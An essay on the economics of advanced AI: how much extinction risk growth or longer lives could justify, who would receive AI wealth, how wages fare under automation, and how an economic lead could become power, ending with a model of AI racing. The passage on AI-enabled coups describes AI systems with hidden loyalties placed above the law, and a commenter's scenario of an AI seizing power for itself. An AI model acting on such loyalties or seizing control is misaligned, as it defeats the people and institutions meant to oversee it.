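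To compare wealth with death, we also need a value for being alive. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) bases this on the value that US regulators and economists typically place on preventing a death, about $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left. That makes each year of life worth $250,000, or about six times what an average American consumes in a year. Economists measure how good an outcome is for someone in units of utility. If we set today's consumption to 1 and the utility of death to 0, life today is worth 6 units.

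With a gamma of 2, the utility of consuming *c* times as much as today is

*u* = 7 − 1/*c*

Suppose a person's utility is 6 today, can never exceed 7 however rich they become, and is 0 if they die. A gamble that brings infinite wealth with probability 1 − *p* and death with probability *p* is worth taking only if 7 × (1 − *p*) is more than 6, so *p* has to be less than 1 in 7.

With a gamma of 1, utility is logarithmic:

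*u* = 6 + ln *c*

Now utility has no upper limit, and every doubling of wealth adds the same amount to it. A thousandfold increase in wealth raises utility from 6 to 12.9, which justifies accepting up to a 53.5% chance of death, and infinite wealth justifies accepting any chance below 100%.

| Wealth multiplied by | Largest acceptable risk of death, gamma = 1 | Gamma = 2 | Gamma = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
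| 2 | 10.4% | 7.7% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 27.7% | 13.0% | 7.6% |
| 1,000 | 53.5% | 14.3% | 7.7% |
| 6,700 (all the sunlight reaching Earth) | 59.5% | 14.3% | 7.7% |
| 3 trillion (all the Sun's light) | 82.7% | 14.3% | 7.7% |
| Infinity | Anything below 100% | 14.3% | 7.7% |

For someone with a gamma of 2, it hardly matters whether the returns from AI are unbounded, because becoming ten times richer provides 90% of the benefit that any increase in wealth could bring. The physical ceiling on returns matters only to people with a gamma of 1 or less. It matters a great deal to them because without it a large enough gain would justify any risk, whereas with it there is a definite limit to the risk they would accept.

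*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) reports that most estimates of gamma are above 1. But economists infer these estimates from ordinary choices, such as how much people work and save. Nobody has observed how people choose when their wealth could rise a thousandfold, and a much richer world would also sell things that no one can buy today.

### Growth against extinction

Jones applies this reasoning to society as a whole. He imagines a planner who cares about everyone and decides how long to run an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year. Each year of use has a 1% chance of killing everyone. Jones says his risk figures are "completely made up" and meant to show how the trade-off works.

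Since a year of life is worth six years of consumption, a 1% chance of losing it is as bad as losing 6% of consumption. The gain is 10%, so the planner turns the AI on. As people get richer, their lives become more valuable relative to further consumption. When a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, the expected loss equals the gain, and the planner turns the AI off.

With a gamma of 1, the planner runs the AI for 40 years, consumption rises 55-fold, and the chance of extinction over that period is 33%. With a gamma of 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the accumulated risk is 4%. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the expected loss is 12% from the start, and the planner never turns the AI on, whether gamma is 1, 2 or 3. Expert estimates of the real risk differ by far more than a factor of two, so no one can use a calculation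 like this to decide what to do.

In a second model, the whole risk comes at once when society adopts the AI. Jones calculates the largest risk worth taking for an AI that brings growth of 10% a year and for one that immediately brings infinite consumption. He also considers an AI that halves the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| Gamma | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
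|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

With a gamma of 2, infinite consumption justifies a risk of 7.1%, half of the 1 in 7 in the simpler gamble. The figure is lower because Jones assumes the economy would grow by 2% a year without AI. In his model, that growth gives people who refuse the gamble half of the possible gain.

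Longer lives justify much more risk than infinite wealth does, because extra wealth is worth less the more people have, while in this model a year of life at age 150 is worth as much as a year at 50, apart from a discount for being further away. In a simple example from Jones, where the same number of people are born each year and the planner doesn't discount the future, doubling everyone's lifespan would justify a 50% chance of extinction.

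Caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. When Jones lowers the discount rate, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption with a gamma of 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy a future that now counts for more. If the AI also extends lives, the lower discount rate instead raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. The 91% figure comes from a case where the planner hardly discounts the world with AI, so the value of that world becomes enormous. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many people think extinction is worse and would accept less risk.

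### How long would people live?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) extends the argument about longer lives. He considers only people alive now, who have about 40 years left on average. If AI could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would die mostly from accidents and violence, and their life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching such an AI would raise their expected lifespan as long as the risk of it killing everyone was below about 97% (1 − 40/1,400).

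This limit depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. With Bostrom's own death rates and a discount rate of 3% a year, it falls to about 44%. Without discounting, it would be 33% if AI added only 20 years to people's lives. The calculation also compares launching now with never launching, although people could wait until the technology was safer. When Bostrom allows for waiting, he often finds it best to develop AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely.

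Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* has drawn strong criticism. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In an online discussion of Bostrom's paper, a reader objected that people also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations, so his result is best read as an estimate of what is in people's self-interest. It helps explain why some people, especially the old or ill, would want AGI soon even if they thought it was very dangerous.

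### A much stricter estimate

Growiec and Prettner reach a far more cautious conclusion. They calculate the chance that AI causes human extinction or permanently removes people from power, often called "p(doom)", from four probabilities: that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives, that it takes over important decisions, that its goals conflict with human welfare, and that its goals are good at first but go wrong later and can't be corrected. If each is 50%, p(doom) is 19%.

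They then ask how much risk a planner should accept. In their main case, gamma is 1.5, the discount rate is 3% a year, and AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30%. The planner accepts at most a 0.28% chance of immediate extinction. If extinction were certain to come eventually, the planner would still develop the AI as long as extinction were at least 196 years away. The acceptable immediate risk is 45% with a gamma of 1 and about one in 87,000 with a gamma of 2.

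These limits are much lower than Jones's mainly because of how Growiec and Prettner value life today. They set utility to zero at the lowest consumption a person can survive on, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that much. With a gamma of 1.5, people already have 99.5% of the highest utility they could ever reach, so AI could raise their utility very little. These assumptions also make a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, or some $17 million for an average American, compared with Jones's $250,000. If a year of life were worth six years of consumption, as Jones assumes, the same model would justify a risk of about 16%.

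Real people accept far more danger for money than the 0.28% figure implies, so it is weak evidence that they would reject the gamble. Even with a risk limit of 16%, anyone who puts p(doom) at 20% or more would still reject it.

Growiec and Prettner also calculate that, with a gamma of 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. If the economy grows at 30% a year, this sacrifice only delays reaching any given level of consumption by about seven years.

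One model assumes that growth can explode only if AI takes over high-level decisions, since slow human decision-making would otherwise limit growth. If people could keep control of the important decisions and still have fast growth, they could get much of the benefit with less of the risk.

### People who would accept more risk

All of these models measure the gains as consumption or years of life, but some people who might control AI mainly want other things. The models also suggest that very rich people shouldn't take large risks for money. For example, someone with a gamma of 2 who consumes 1,000 times as much as the average American already has a utility of 6.999 out of a possible 7, so even infinite wealth would justify only a 1 in 7,000 chance of death. Jones makes the more general point that poor people should be more willing than rich people to gamble on AI.

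Yet Growiec and Prettner report that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who run leading AI companies, have mentioned estimates of p(doom) of about 10–25%. If their gamma were 2, a desire for more consumption couldn't explain why someone that rich would accept such a risk. A lower gamma could explain it, since with a gamma of 1 the same person would accept a 35% risk to become another thousand times richer. These leaders might also hope to live much longer, or believe that rivals would build the AI anyway, so that stopping would protect nobody.

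Power is another possible motive, and the curves above don't show how quickly it loses value. Someone who valued ruling the world as much as everything else in their life would accept a 50% chance of death to do it. People who care mostly about rank gain little when everyone gets richer together, but they may gain a lot from being first. The physical ceiling doesn't matter to them, because an economy of any size has a richest person.

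Some people think that twice as many happy people are twice as good. On this view, the value of growth never levels off the way it does for one person's consumption, and a thousandfold larger population could justify a 99.9% risk of extinction, but only if refusing the gamble meant staying at today's size forever. If refusing only meant waiting, the same view would justify great caution. In a future lasting a million years, a ten-year delay loses roughly one part in 100,000 of the value, so waiting would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by even 0.001 percentage points. People who share this view can therefore disagree about whether to hurry, depending on whether they think the opportunity will last.

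### Gambling with other people's lives

Jones's planner counts everyone's gains and losses, but a company's owner doesn't have to. Suppose a founder with average consumption would become 1,000 times richer if an AI succeeded, while everyone else would become 20% richer. With a gamma of 2, the founder would accept up to a 14.3% chance that everyone dies, while the rest of the population would accept up to 2.7%. The founder would therefore take any risk between those two numbers, even though everyone else would reject it. If the harm would fall only on other people, a purely selfish founder would accept any risk.

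Even a selfish person who gained no more than anyone else might accept more risk than humanity should. They would lose only the decades they have left, while extinction would also end all future generations. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that risks of a few percent can easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors should take even bigger ones. For this reason, better safety methods may sometimes increase the danger. In the founder example, the founder would launch if a new method cut the risk from 20% to 10%, and everyone else would then face a 10% risk instead of none.

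Growiec and Prettner worry that a few political leaders or heads of AI companies will make the decision, and that these people, judging by their careers, are unusually willing to take this kind of risk. That is plausible, since cautious people rarely start risky companies, but Growiec and Prettner offer no measurements to support it.

Economists usually propose making people pay for the harm they might cause, but the amounts here are too large. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year of GDP per person. For 340 million Americans, the total is $34 trillion, far more than any company could pay in damages, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue. Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk is justified in most of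 the cases he considers, even if future generations are given no weight. An owner who considered only private gains and losses would have little reason to spend nearly that much.

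## Who would receive the wealth

A founder who expected to become 1,000 times richer might accept a large risk, but founders usually keep only a small part of what their technology is worth. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that US innovators since the Second World War have kept about 2.2% of the value of their innovations. Most of the rest has gone to other people, largely through lower prices.

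### How much innovators keep

Nordhaus counted only profits above the normal return on investment and risk. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary of his study, gives the two estimates behind the result. In the first year, an innovator keeps about 7% of the gain to society. That share then shrinks by about 20% a year, as patents expire, competitors copy the idea and better products replace it. If the gain to society lasts indefinitely and people discount the future at a rate *d*, the innovator's share of the total is roughly

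0.07 × *d* / (*d* + 0.2)

At a discount rate of about 9%, innovators would keep 2.2%, and even at a very high rate they would keep no more than 7%. Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, added estimates for major industries and again concluded that innovators keep a tiny fraction.

The average covers very different industries. A drug company with a strong patent may keep much of its drug's value, while most of the benefit of better weather forecasting goes to people other than those who improved it. Nordhaus saw some evidence that computer and internet companies kept even less than the average, because competitors could enter easily and information is expensive to produce but cheap to copy. AI models are also expensive to produce and cheap to copy.

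Investors have previously overestimated how much innovators keep of the gains they create. The value of US computer, software and telecommunications companies rose by about $6 trillion between 1995 and 2000. Nordhaus calculated that a rise of this size would have been justified if the companies could keep 90% of the gains from much faster productivity growth. At his estimate of the share that innovators keep, the same growth justified a rise of only $400 billion.

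If AI added $30 trillion a year to output, about the size of the US economy today, even 2.2% of that would be $660 billion a year. The 2.2% also leaves out normal profits, such as the return people earn from owning data centres and robots without having invented anything. If machines did all the work, that return would be nearly all of the economy's income. So Nordhaus's estimate is a reason to doubt that AI developers would get most of the gains, but it is little help in predicting how much the owners of machines in general would get.

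### Competition and copying

An AI company can charge a high price only while its customers can't get something as good elsewhere. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot began selling access to its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model cost half as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and that the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it at 55, against 58 for Opus 5.5.

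Less than two weeks later, Moonshot published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with enough chips can run an open-weight model like this one, so rival sellers can push its price down towards the cost of running it. Its developer then earns little from it, though the owners of the chips still get paid.

Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best models that companies sold to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier in the year, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months, using its own index of general ability.

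The lag seems to be longer for some kinds of work. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity, though Mantell and Stewart (2026) warn in *The Epoch Brief* that some of the scores come from only a few tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. An earlier comparison on LessWrong, *How far behind are open models?*, found lags of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with secret questions, so public tests may make open models look closer than they are.

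A company whose models are several months ahead still has something to sell. The newsletter Interconnects describes a market in which costs fall dramatically once an open model can do a task, while the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. The leading company has to keep innovating to stay profitable, because each advance earns high profits only briefly.

Competitors can also catch up through distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. A company that sells access to its best model therefore also sells the material for copying it. US security agencies and AI companies have accused Chinese developers of distillation. The commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, reports Moonshot's reply that its previous model, K3, improved because of original design work. 佘 also argues that K3.1 Pro refutes the idea that all Chinese progress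 comes from distillation, because it came out after Anthropic had strengthened its defences.

That is weak evidence, since Moonshot has an interest in denying the accusation and the defences may have reduced distillation without stopping it. How much distillation contributes matters for profits. If it explains most of the catching up, leading companies could lengthen their lead by restricting access to their models, but this would achieve much less if competitors mostly rely on their own research.

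### When a lead widens

A company can also keep its best model to itself. It then earns nothing from selling the model, but it can use it to do research or run other businesses, and competitors can't train on the model's answers. Raschka's figures don't cover such models, so the leading companies may be further ahead than the figures suggest.

Whether a lead grows depends on how much it helps the leader and how quickly others can copy. Measure the lead in doublings, so that a company whose AI is four times as capable as its rival's is two doublings ahead. Suppose each doubling of the lead lets the leader improve by an extra *f* doublings a year, because better AI speeds up its research or earns money for more chips. Suppose copying lets the rival close the gap at a rate *c* a year. The lead then grows at the rate

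*f* − *c*

and it widens only if *f* is larger than *c*. With *f* = 0.3 and *c* = 0.8, the lead halves in about 17 months. If the leader stops selling its best model and *c* falls to 0.1, the lead doubles in about three and a half years.

Faster progress can also widen a leader's advantage in capability, even if a rival stays the same number of months behind. If capability doubles once a year, a rival three months behind has a model 16% less capable than the leader's. If progress sped up to one doubling a month, as it might for a while with returns to research above 1, the same three months would leave the rival with one eighth of the leader's capability.

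So far the gap shows little sign of widening. Raschka's list of lags at release includes 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. But people did most AI research for much of this period, so the figures are a poor guide to how the gap would change if AI did all of it.

Users could strengthen the loop too. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed companies might pull ahead by training their models directly on user feedback. A company with more users would then have a better model, which would attract more users. The developer of an open-weight model gets less of this feedback because other companies run many of the copies.

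Even if everyone had the same models, some would have more chips to run them on. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If a free model can do a worker's job but few chips are available to run it, most of the profit goes to whoever owns the chips.

### Wages and income from capital

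Besides the division of wealth between AI companies, automation also affects how income is divided between workers and the owners of machines. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models work as many tasks that can't easily replace one another. In the model, people can do all the tasks, while machines can do only the simpler ones at first and gradually become able to do more complex ones.

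At first this raises wages, because people can concentrate on the tasks that machines can't do and the economy produces more. Later, too many people have to share too few tasks. People remain scarcer than machines as long as the share of tasks that machines can do is below

*K* / (*K* + *L*)

where *K* is the amount of work machines could do and *L* the amount people could do. If machines could do ten times as much work as people, the threshold is 10/11, or 91%. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples with this ratio, wages rise until machines can do a little over 80% of tasks. They then fall by about 85% before the threshold.

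Past that point, a worker earns only what a machine would earn for the same work. At an interest rate of 20%, a $30,000 robot that lasts five years would cost its owner about $12,000 a year in interest and wear, before electricity and computing. If it works around the clock, it does more than four full-time jobs, so no firm would pay a person to do one of those jobs for more than about $3,000 a year plus the cost of the electricity and computing saved.

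Korinek and Suh simulate four paths.

| Scenario | What machines can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Each year, another 1% of the tasks that are left | Rise roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
| AGI in 20 years | Every task after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| AGI in 5 years | Every task after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
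| Burst of automation | Many tasks within a few years, then more at a slow pace | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

Wages recover in the last scenario because people keep building machines until there are so many that human labour becomes scarce again for the tasks only people can do. If no such tasks are left, wages can't recover this way.

If people always have some tasks left to do, the pace of automation determines how fast wages grow in the long run. With Korinek and Suh's parameter values, wages grow fastest, at 18% a year, when machines take over 9% of the remaining tasks each year. When machines take over 15%, wages grow by only 6% a year, because people can't build machines quickly enough to keep labour scarce. When machines take over more than 18%, wages stop growing and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

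People who own no capital could be better off than today even if workers' share of income fell toward zero. If AI also speeds up research, machines and workers both become more productive, and wages can rise again. But if machines could do every task and already did ten times as much work as people, workers would receive one eleventh of all income. Four more doublings of the number of machines would reduce that to 0.6%.

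Owning chips would provide exceptional returns only while they are scarce. After a sudden advance in AI, Korinek and Suh expect chips to earn very high returns, because each one can replace an expensive worker. Investors would then build more chips until they earned no more than other capital, although this could take a long time.

Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, that receives 10% of all income, and otherwise assume business as usual. In their model, wages peak after about ten years. After 25 years people are no longer scarcer than machines, even though some tasks still need people. Growth eventually stops, because each new machine has less of the fixed resource to work with. The owners of the resource still receive 10% of a much larger output without building anything.

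A government could protect wages by limiting automation. In Korinek and Suh's simulation, this reduces output only slightly at first, but eventually the economy loses almost all the output that full automation would have made possible. Taxing the owners of machines would be a much cheaper way to support workers, if the government could still collect the tax.

### Would ownership survive?

Large fortunes have rarely given anyone control over the distant future. One reason is that people have been the most productive resource, and an owner can't decide what the next generation of workers will want or whom they will work for. Those workers can ask for higher pay or start competing businesses. But whoever builds a machine can own it, along with the machines it builds. If machines did all the work, including management, an owner who kept reinvesting could keep their share of the world economy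 indefinitely. A patient owner might even increase that share. Someone with 1% of all capital, growing at 20% a year while everyone else's grew at 15%, would have nearly 8% after 50 years.

Scott Alexander discusses a similar argument in his Astral Codex Ten post *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*. If AI does all the work of founding companies and gives everyone equally good investment advice, everyone would earn the same return. People who were rich when this began would then stay rich, and nobody else could catch up by working.

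The landed aristocracy is a historical counterexample. Before the Industrial Revolution, a small class of landowners held most of the capital in almost every society and usually controlled its politics. Within 100 to 200 years, these landowners had lost most of their relative power, in many countries without violence. Most of the new wealth came from factories and other businesses that had hardly existed before. Their founders often started with a small loan and reinvested the profits. Landowners who wanted a share had to guess which businesses would succeed, and many businesses weren't looking for investors. Landowners also competed with one another for tenants and didn't know how much a factory could earn, so they couldn't charge rents high enough to take most of the gain.

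Something like this could happen again, but only if newcomers get a large part of the new capital. The sunlight reaching Earth allows about 13 more doublings of output. If existing owners lost 1% of their share with each doubling, they would keep 88% of it after 13 doublings. If they lost 20% each time, they would keep about 5%.

The aristocrats also lost much of their position to other owners of capital. So their decline is good evidence that particular fortunes can shrink in a fast-growing economy, but weak evidence that owning capital would stop mattering. With advanced AI, the new owners might include AI systems, if people let them hold money and run companies. Human shareholders who couldn't follow what an AI-run company was doing would have little control over it.

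Choosing the right investments would be hard in any case. Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten that IBM did not get rich from the computer revolution, nor Yahoo from the internet. He thinks Nvidia could be a good investment early on, but that its contribution is purely intellectual work, which a superintelligent AI could do instead. He suggests that an investor would eventually want to switch to physical capital, and that land on Earth would become more valuable.

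**Taxes.** A tax on wealth could cancel a patient owner's advantage. Suppose a fortune earns 30% a year in an economy growing at 25%. A 10% annual wealth tax would cut the fortune's growth to 17% a year, and its share of the economy would halve in about ten and a half years. Alexander thinks it fairly likely that governments would intervene, because voters who oppose wealth taxes today might feel differently about immortal, unemployed billionaires. He adds that enough taxation would eventually lead to equality, but this is true only if the government spreads the proceeds widely and new fortunes don't replace the old ones. It also assumes that voters still have influence over rulers who may no longer need their labour.

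Private promises can also limit an owner's gains, as OpenAI's former cap on investors' returns did, but a company can renegotiate a promise more easily than a tax.

A government could also seize the machines. Owners can't move a power plant or a large data centre abroad as quickly as they can move money. A 5% chance of losing everything each year reduces the expected value of a profit due in 20 years by 64%, before any other discounting. The risk might grow with the fortune, since a government has more reason to seize half of the economy than a single factory.

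**Money might lose its value.** In *Some Economic Incentives Facing a Business*, Miller imagines a company whose AI could earn trillions for its investors but could also make money worthless. Money would become worthless if everyone died, or if new rulers handed out wealth regardless of who had owned what. Shares would be useless in either case, so investors price them by what they would earn if money kept its value.

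For example, suppose one company has a cautious project that would certainly make its shares worth $90. Another has a reckless project with a 40% chance of killing everyone, which would otherwise make its shares worth $120. No small investor can change which project succeeds, and the reckless company's shares are worth more in every future where money is useful, so each investor does better by holding them. The market would therefore value the reckless company more highly, even though its shares are worth only $72 on average if they count as worthless when everyone dies.

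The prospect of a good outcome can distort the company's choices in the same way. If AI created a utopia without money, the shares would be just as worthless as if everyone had died. Miller argues that the company might therefore deliberately make its software incompatible with methods for building a friendly AGI.

In a reply published with Miller's chapter in 2012, the economist Robin Hanson accepts the logic but considers the assumptions extreme. Miller imagines one publicly traded company that develops the whole system alone and remakes the world overnight. Hanson thinks private companies are more likely to attempt something so ambitious. They made 54.5% of US business investment in buildings and equipment in 2007, and 83.2% of them are managed by a controlling shareholder. Such an owner would probably consider what happens if money loses its value.

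Hanson is right that control by one person removes part of the problem, since an owner who wants to stay alive has a reason to avoid the reckless project. But that owner might still accept far more risk than everyone else would. The incentive Miller describes affects any company that raises money from outside investors who can't influence the outcome and who get paid only if money still matters, even if there are several such companies and change is gradual.

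## How an economic lead becomes power, and why rivals race

A billionaire whose assets a government can seize is rich but not very powerful. The government's power is also limited, because it needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and other governments may be stronger. Advanced AI could loosen these limits. A country that led in AI might grow until every other economy was tiny by comparison, or make more weapons than all other countries combined. Within a country, a small group might be able to rule without much help from the population.

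Bostrom calls a lead big enough for complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage". A government that expects a rival to gain one through AI has reason to race, or to attack first.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Suppose a country with a quarter of world output automates its industry and doubles its output every year, while output everywhere else stays the same. After five years, without using force, it produces 32 times as much as it did at the start and has about 91% of world output.

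This result depends heavily on the other countries not growing. If they copy the technology after two years and then double every year too, the leader's share levels off at 57%. A two-year head start gives the leader four times the production of a rival that started at the same size, but the ratio never rises above four.

The lead keeps widening only if growth accelerates. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) uses a model in which a country's growth rate is proportional to its output. If one country starts with twice the output of another, then by the time the larger has grown tenfold, the smaller has grown only 1.8-fold, and the ratio of their outputs has risen from 2 to 11.

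Trade changes this, because countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other countries could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country or bloc would need more than half of world output to be sure of outgrowing the rest. Forethought thinks AI could raise the US share to about 70%, by analogy with Britain's rise during the Industrial Revolution. It also points out that the United States and its allies together already have more than half.

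No country can make advanced chips alone, so a leader that cut off trade would hurt itself too. If its economy had been doubling every year and output fell to a third, recovery would take 19 months at the same growth rate. But if the missing imports were the machines that make chips, growth would slow until the country learned to build them.

Forethought considers the most serious objection to be that other countries could copy the leader. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. An American AI might show German workers how to build robots in a German factory, and the robots would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that make American companies richer. It might block sales to authoritarian rivals, but cutting off other democracies would be much less popular.

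A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replies that leaks would become rare once AI did all the research, since no human researchers would be left to talk or spy. On this view, even a small country could outgrow the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, if nobody attacked or embargoed it. This is a good point about research secrets, but buyers could still learn from products by taking them apart.

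The members of a winning bloc would also have to trust one another. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. This risk is smaller for a single country because its government can stop part of the economy from breaking away.

Space could make a temporary lead permanent. A leader confined to Earth would eventually run into physical limits, and its rivals would catch up. But if the leader had already claimed most of the energy and materials in the solar system, its rivals would have few resources left to grow with.

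Forethought also asks whether one company could outgrow the rest of the world. Suppose a company has the only advanced AI and buys $1 trillion of machinery, while the rest of the world has $400 trillion. To overtake the world, its machinery would have to double almost nine times before a competitor catches up. With a nine-month lead, it would have to double every month. If it doubled once a year, the company would need almost nine years, and its government would have to not intervene during that time.

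### Weapons without workers or soldiers

A country with four times its rival's output can match the rival's military spending with a much smaller share of its economy, needing only 5% if the rival spends 20%. Today armies also need people who are willing to fight, so a big economy isn't enough. Autonomous weapons built in automated factories would remove that limit, so a country of five million people with enough robots could field a larger force than a country of a billion.

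New weapons have changed who holds power before. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) retells an argument that bronze was so scarce in the ancient world that only a small elite of charioteers could afford bronze weapons, and they dominated everyone else. Iron was common enough to arm large numbers of ordinary men, so power and wealth became less concentrated. Autonomous weapons could concentrate power again, because whoever owned the factories would not need large numbers of soldiers.

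In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that a lead in AI would quickly turn into military dominance. They cite research on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that military strength depends mainly on large numbers of important weapons, such as drones. Better software doesn't produce those by itself, and robots have improved slowly. Binder estimates that the first doubling of physical output would take four or five years, which supports their doubt, at least for the early years.

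They also question how large a lead would have to be. Very advanced AI might defeat an opponent who has today's AI, but not one who is only slightly behind. An opponent can stay close by stealing the leader's AI. In 2025 most observers put AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where level 5 means a company can keep out the most determined state hackers.

Nuclear weapons are another obstacle. A country with a hundredth of the leader's output could still destroy the leader's cities, so a fourfold advantage in production would not be enough to dominate a nuclear power. The leader would need a way to disable or intercept the missiles, and such a breakthrough is much harder to predict than the number of drones a factory can make.

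Patel (2026) objects more broadly, in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, that if intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals in many areas, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. But Stalin's power came largely from an organisation whose members obeyed him. A brilliant AI without factories, weapons or followers would not have that kind of power, though its owner might already have all three.

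### Ruling without needing people

A state that lives off taxes on people's work has a reason to educate them, keep them healthy and protect their property. Oil revenue weakens that reason, because the state only needs enough people and roads to get the oil to a port. The result is often poverty and bad government, which economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect AI to cause a similar "intelligence curse". They argue that if machines do the work, governments will get their revenue from a few companies, and neither the companies nor the governments will gain anything by investing in ordinary people.

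Taxes on companies provided 11.5% of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022, while Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil. Drago and Laine suggest watching whether the share from company taxes rises towards Saudi Arabia's share from oil. They think the intelligence curse would be stronger than the resource curse, because AI doesn't run out, and because even an oil state needs human soldiers and officials.

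But oil states have turned out very differently from one another. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that rulers who fear a revolt spend money on welfare to prevent one.

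Norway has done better still, saving over $300,000 per citizen from its oil income. It was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil. Research cited by Drago and Laine found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but countries that were already fairly democratic did not.

The Norwegian example seems more relevant to AI than the Omani one. As Drago and Laine point out, a government with automated surveillance and armed drones would have little reason to fear a revolt. But voters and courts might keep control of AI revenue if they were already in control when it arrived.

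Competition between countries wouldn't necessarily force governments to neglect people. If output had risen 100-fold, giving everyone today's standard of living would cost at most 1% of it. If the economy would otherwise grow at a continuous rate of 0.8 a year, and diverting 1% of investment lowered that rate by 1%, to 0.792, the economy would be 8% smaller after ten years. Few countries would lose a war because of that. The pressure to neglect people would be much greater early on, when output had only doubled and the same support could cost half of it.

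A more lasting problem is that people who depend on a ruler's generosity can't do much if it ends. If nobody needs their work, they can't put pressure on the ruler by striking.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) applies similar reasoning to people who already hold high office. Even dictators depend on soldiers and officials who can refuse orders, and replacing those people with AI could remove that check. The danger is greatest if AI systems in the army or government put loyalty to one leader above the law, if someone has given them a hidden loyalty, or if only a few people have access to the most capable systems. Such a coup could happen in a democracy, and heads of state, military officials and the heads of AI companies would be in the best position to carry it out.

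All of this requires AI far more capable than anything that existed when Forethought published the report, and some of it requires governments and armies to give AI important jobs. They could refuse or insist on safeguards. Forethought recommends independently checking AI for hidden loyalties, buying military AI from several suppliers, and making sure no single person commands enough of it to seize power.

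A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that people who tried to stage a coup with AI would probably make it easy for the AI to take power for itself. They would have to remove the humans who could have kept the AI in check, then trust it to seize control and hand that control to them. This risk might discourage a careful plotter, but it wouldn't make anyone else safer.

### A model of the race

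If being first might bring this much power, each competitor has a reason to hurry, even if that means taking less care over safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to work out how much safety competitors would give up.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's ability is a random number between 0 and *µ*. Each team also chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

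Suppose no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *x*, its chance of winning rises by *x*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to the team. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added *x* to the risk of disaster for nothing. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain and the loss are equal:

*s* × *e* / *µ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*)

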